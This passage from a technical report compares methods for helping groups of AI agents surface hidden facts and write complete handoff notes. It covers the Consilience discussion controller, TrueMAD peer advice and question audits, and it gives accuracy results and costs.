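A record of a model's internal states for 100,000 tokens would take about 26 gigabytes, compared with less than one megabyte for the text. Different models would need a way to translate the numbers in that record, and a person couldn't read them to check whether they included the failed backup. None of the studies discussed here measures whether internal states preserve decisive facts better than prose does.

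### Steering a group discussion

In a group, one agent may hold the decisive fact without mentioning it. *Consilience*, from August 2026, adds a controller that decides what kind of message the group needs next. The controller doesn't answer the question itself. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The system combines these reports with an assessment of the latest message.
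2. The controller proposes an action. It can challenge the leading option, ask an agent to explain a disagreement, request a new fact, or invite a quiet agent to contribute. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.
3. The system tries out every available action and replaces the proposal if it turns out much worse than the best one.
4. One agent writes the message. For a challenge or an explanation, this is the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. For the other two requests, it is the agent that has spoken least.

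To compare actions, the system gives the resulting discussion a score, where lower is better:

*J* = *a*₁*H* + *a*₂*D* + *a*₃*R* + *a*₄*C* + *a*₅*P* − *a*₆*G*.

Here *H* is the group's uncertainty, *D* its disagreement, *R* how much the latest message repeats, *C* the length of the discussion, *P* a warning of premature agreement and *G* the new evidence in the latest message. The weights *a*₁ to *a*₆ are fixed in advance. *P* is above zero when the group becomes more than 70 percent confident early on even though the latest message added little evidence.

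An action's *regret* is how much higher *J* ends up than it would have with the best available action. The system sets its limit on regret from earlier discussions. With 19 of them and a target of 90 percent, the limit is the 18th smallest regret among the controller's proposals at that round. In a new discussion of the same kind, the proposal's regret will stay within the limit at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee concerns *J*, and a discussion with a good *J* can still end in a wrong answer.

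Suppose two agents keep repeating that the migration scripts passed, and a third has read the backup log. The controller would detect high confidence and little new evidence, and issue a challenge. If the third agent has doubts about the migration, its beliefs probably differ most from the others', so the controller would select it to speak.

On the HiddenBench tasks, where each agent holds a private fact, a controller with simple rules averaged 83 percent accuracy across 12 models. Groups that spoke in a fixed order averaged 26 percent, and agents that were given all the facts and didn't discuss them averaged about 70 percent. On a second set of tasks, which involved travel planning, the best controller raised accuracy from 49.8 to 66.8 percent.

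Much of the gain on HiddenBench may come from the wording of the requests. The system tells speakers to share relevant evidence and point out any option the evidence rules out, whereas HiddenBench's ordinary instructions don't mention that other agents have different information. Simply making every agent disclose its facts at the start had also worked well on some of these tasks.

Trying out every action seems to add little. The same 12 models averaged about 82 percent with the rule-based controller, which skips this step, although the two results may not cover the same tasks. In a group of four, trying out every action takes four candidate messages and 16 new belief reports for each message the group keeps.

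Requests for evidence helped most in the version where a language model chose the actions and could end the discussion. Its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 70.8 percent without requests for new facts, and to 69.2 percent without invitations to quiet agents. Other versions lost less, and one improved without the requests for new facts. No version can bring out a fact that no agent in the group has.

### Making agents answer each other's reasoning

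*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a different weakness of group discussion, which is that nobody in an ordinary debate has to respond to a particular argument. Its method, TrueMAD, adds a step before each revision. Every agent reads each other agent's reasoning and writes to that agent individually to support the argument, point out an error, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Each agent then sees all the other answers and the advice addressed to it, and revises its own answer. It may reject the advice.

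With four agents, this adds 12 messages before each revision. Over five rounds, the number of model calls rises from 20 to 68. The table shows the average accuracy of individual agents running on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Questions | Ordinary debate | TrueMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.8% | 35.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 54.1% | 58.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 77.9% | 79.3% |

With TrueMAD, the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 3.5 percentage points on average. To test whether the extra calls alone could explain the improvement, Bao and colleagues used the same number of calls for general notes about the debate or for agents' criticism of their own answers. Individual accuracy was 2.6 points higher with TrueMAD than with general notes, and 3.2 points higher than with self-criticism. The first answers differed between these runs, so the researchers treat the comparison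 as supporting evidence, not proof.

TrueMAD also helped when only one of the four agents had the correct mathematics answer. At least one other agent was also right after the next round in 55 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent in ordinary debate. But when at most one agent was right at the start, final accuracy was only about 15 to 17 percent on the three sets of questions. Every agent had the complete question, so these results don't show whether the advice would bring out a fact that only one agent had. An agent that had read the backup log might see that the planner's argument assumed a backup, but an agent that hadn't would have to question the assumption without evidence.

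### Auditing a note before use

The kind of questions that Liu used to grade notes could also test a note before anyone acts on it:

1. Write questions whose answers the next step needs, and include "the note does not say" as a possible answer.
2. Give the questions to a reader that has the note but not the record.
3. Have a second reader answer them from the record.
4. Correct the note wherever the answers differ, and repeat the test.

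For the checker's report in the database example, the results might look like this:

| Question | From the note | From the record |
|---|---|---|
| Did all the migration scripts pass? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the new server have enough space? | Yes | Yes |
| When did the last successful backup finish? | The note does not say | Two nights ago |
| May the move start tonight? | Yes | No |

The third question reveals the missing fact, and the fourth shows that it changes the decision. Asking for the time of the last successful backup is better than asking whether the note mentions backups, because a vague mention wouldn't give the time. The fourth question also catches a note that includes the failure but leaves it until after the move.

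This method depends on someone thinking of the third question. A checker that considered only the scripts and the disk would probably write questions only about those. The planner is better placed because it can go through its timetable and ask what the company would need if each step failed. The wording of the question also matters. In the version where the backup took four seconds, "Did the log report an error?" would get the reassuring answer "no".

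Fox and colleagues' method is to list the facts in the record and look for each one in the note. The checker doesn't need to think of the right question, but still has to judge which missing facts matter. The method also missed most of the incomplete notes.

The reading step seems fairly dependable. Liu's two reader models usually agreed, and the main reader was right in all ten disagreements sampled. But a note that passes the audit may still be hard to use. Several notes Liu's team wrote for the artificial worlds contained every rule, yet the test model couldn't play well enough from them until someone reworded them. Liu used the questions for research, so the experiments don't show how many bad decisions an audit would prevent.

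### The repairs compared

| Repair | Incompleteness it addresses | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from the record | Facts not yet worked out, or lost in earlier notes | Liu: 70–82% of the loss recovered on the worst worlds | Repeated reading of a growing record |
| Fixed fields | Weakened conditions, lost commitments | Li, Maeda and colleagues: 52.1% of tasks fully correct, 42.8% with prose | Designing and updating the fields |
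| References to originals | Details left out | Li, Maeda and colleagues: notes kept 93.0% of file paths, recent excerpts 12.6% | Storage, and a reader that opens the files |
| Questions to the writer | Gaps the reader suspects | Chu and Shen: correct answers rose from 74 to 100 of 100 | Delay, and keeping the writer or its record available |
| Checks by the reader | Missing or weakened conditions | Sun and colleagues: forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0% | A new check for every reader |
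| Full record | Anything a summary would drop | Li, Maeda and colleagues: 57.9% of tasks fully correct | Long prompts that people can't read quickly |
| Internal states | Anything a summary would drop | No measurement in these studies | Very large files that people can't read |
| Discussion controller | Private facts nobody mentions | *Consilience*: 83% correct, 26% in a fixed order | Four candidate messages for each one kept |
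| Advice to a specific peer | Flawed arguments nobody answers | Bao and colleagues: majority vote up 3.5 points | 68 model calls instead of 20 |
| Question audit | Omissions, errors and weakened conditions | Liu: readers agreed on 91.1% of judgements, but no test before a real handoff | Two extra readings, and knowing what to ask |
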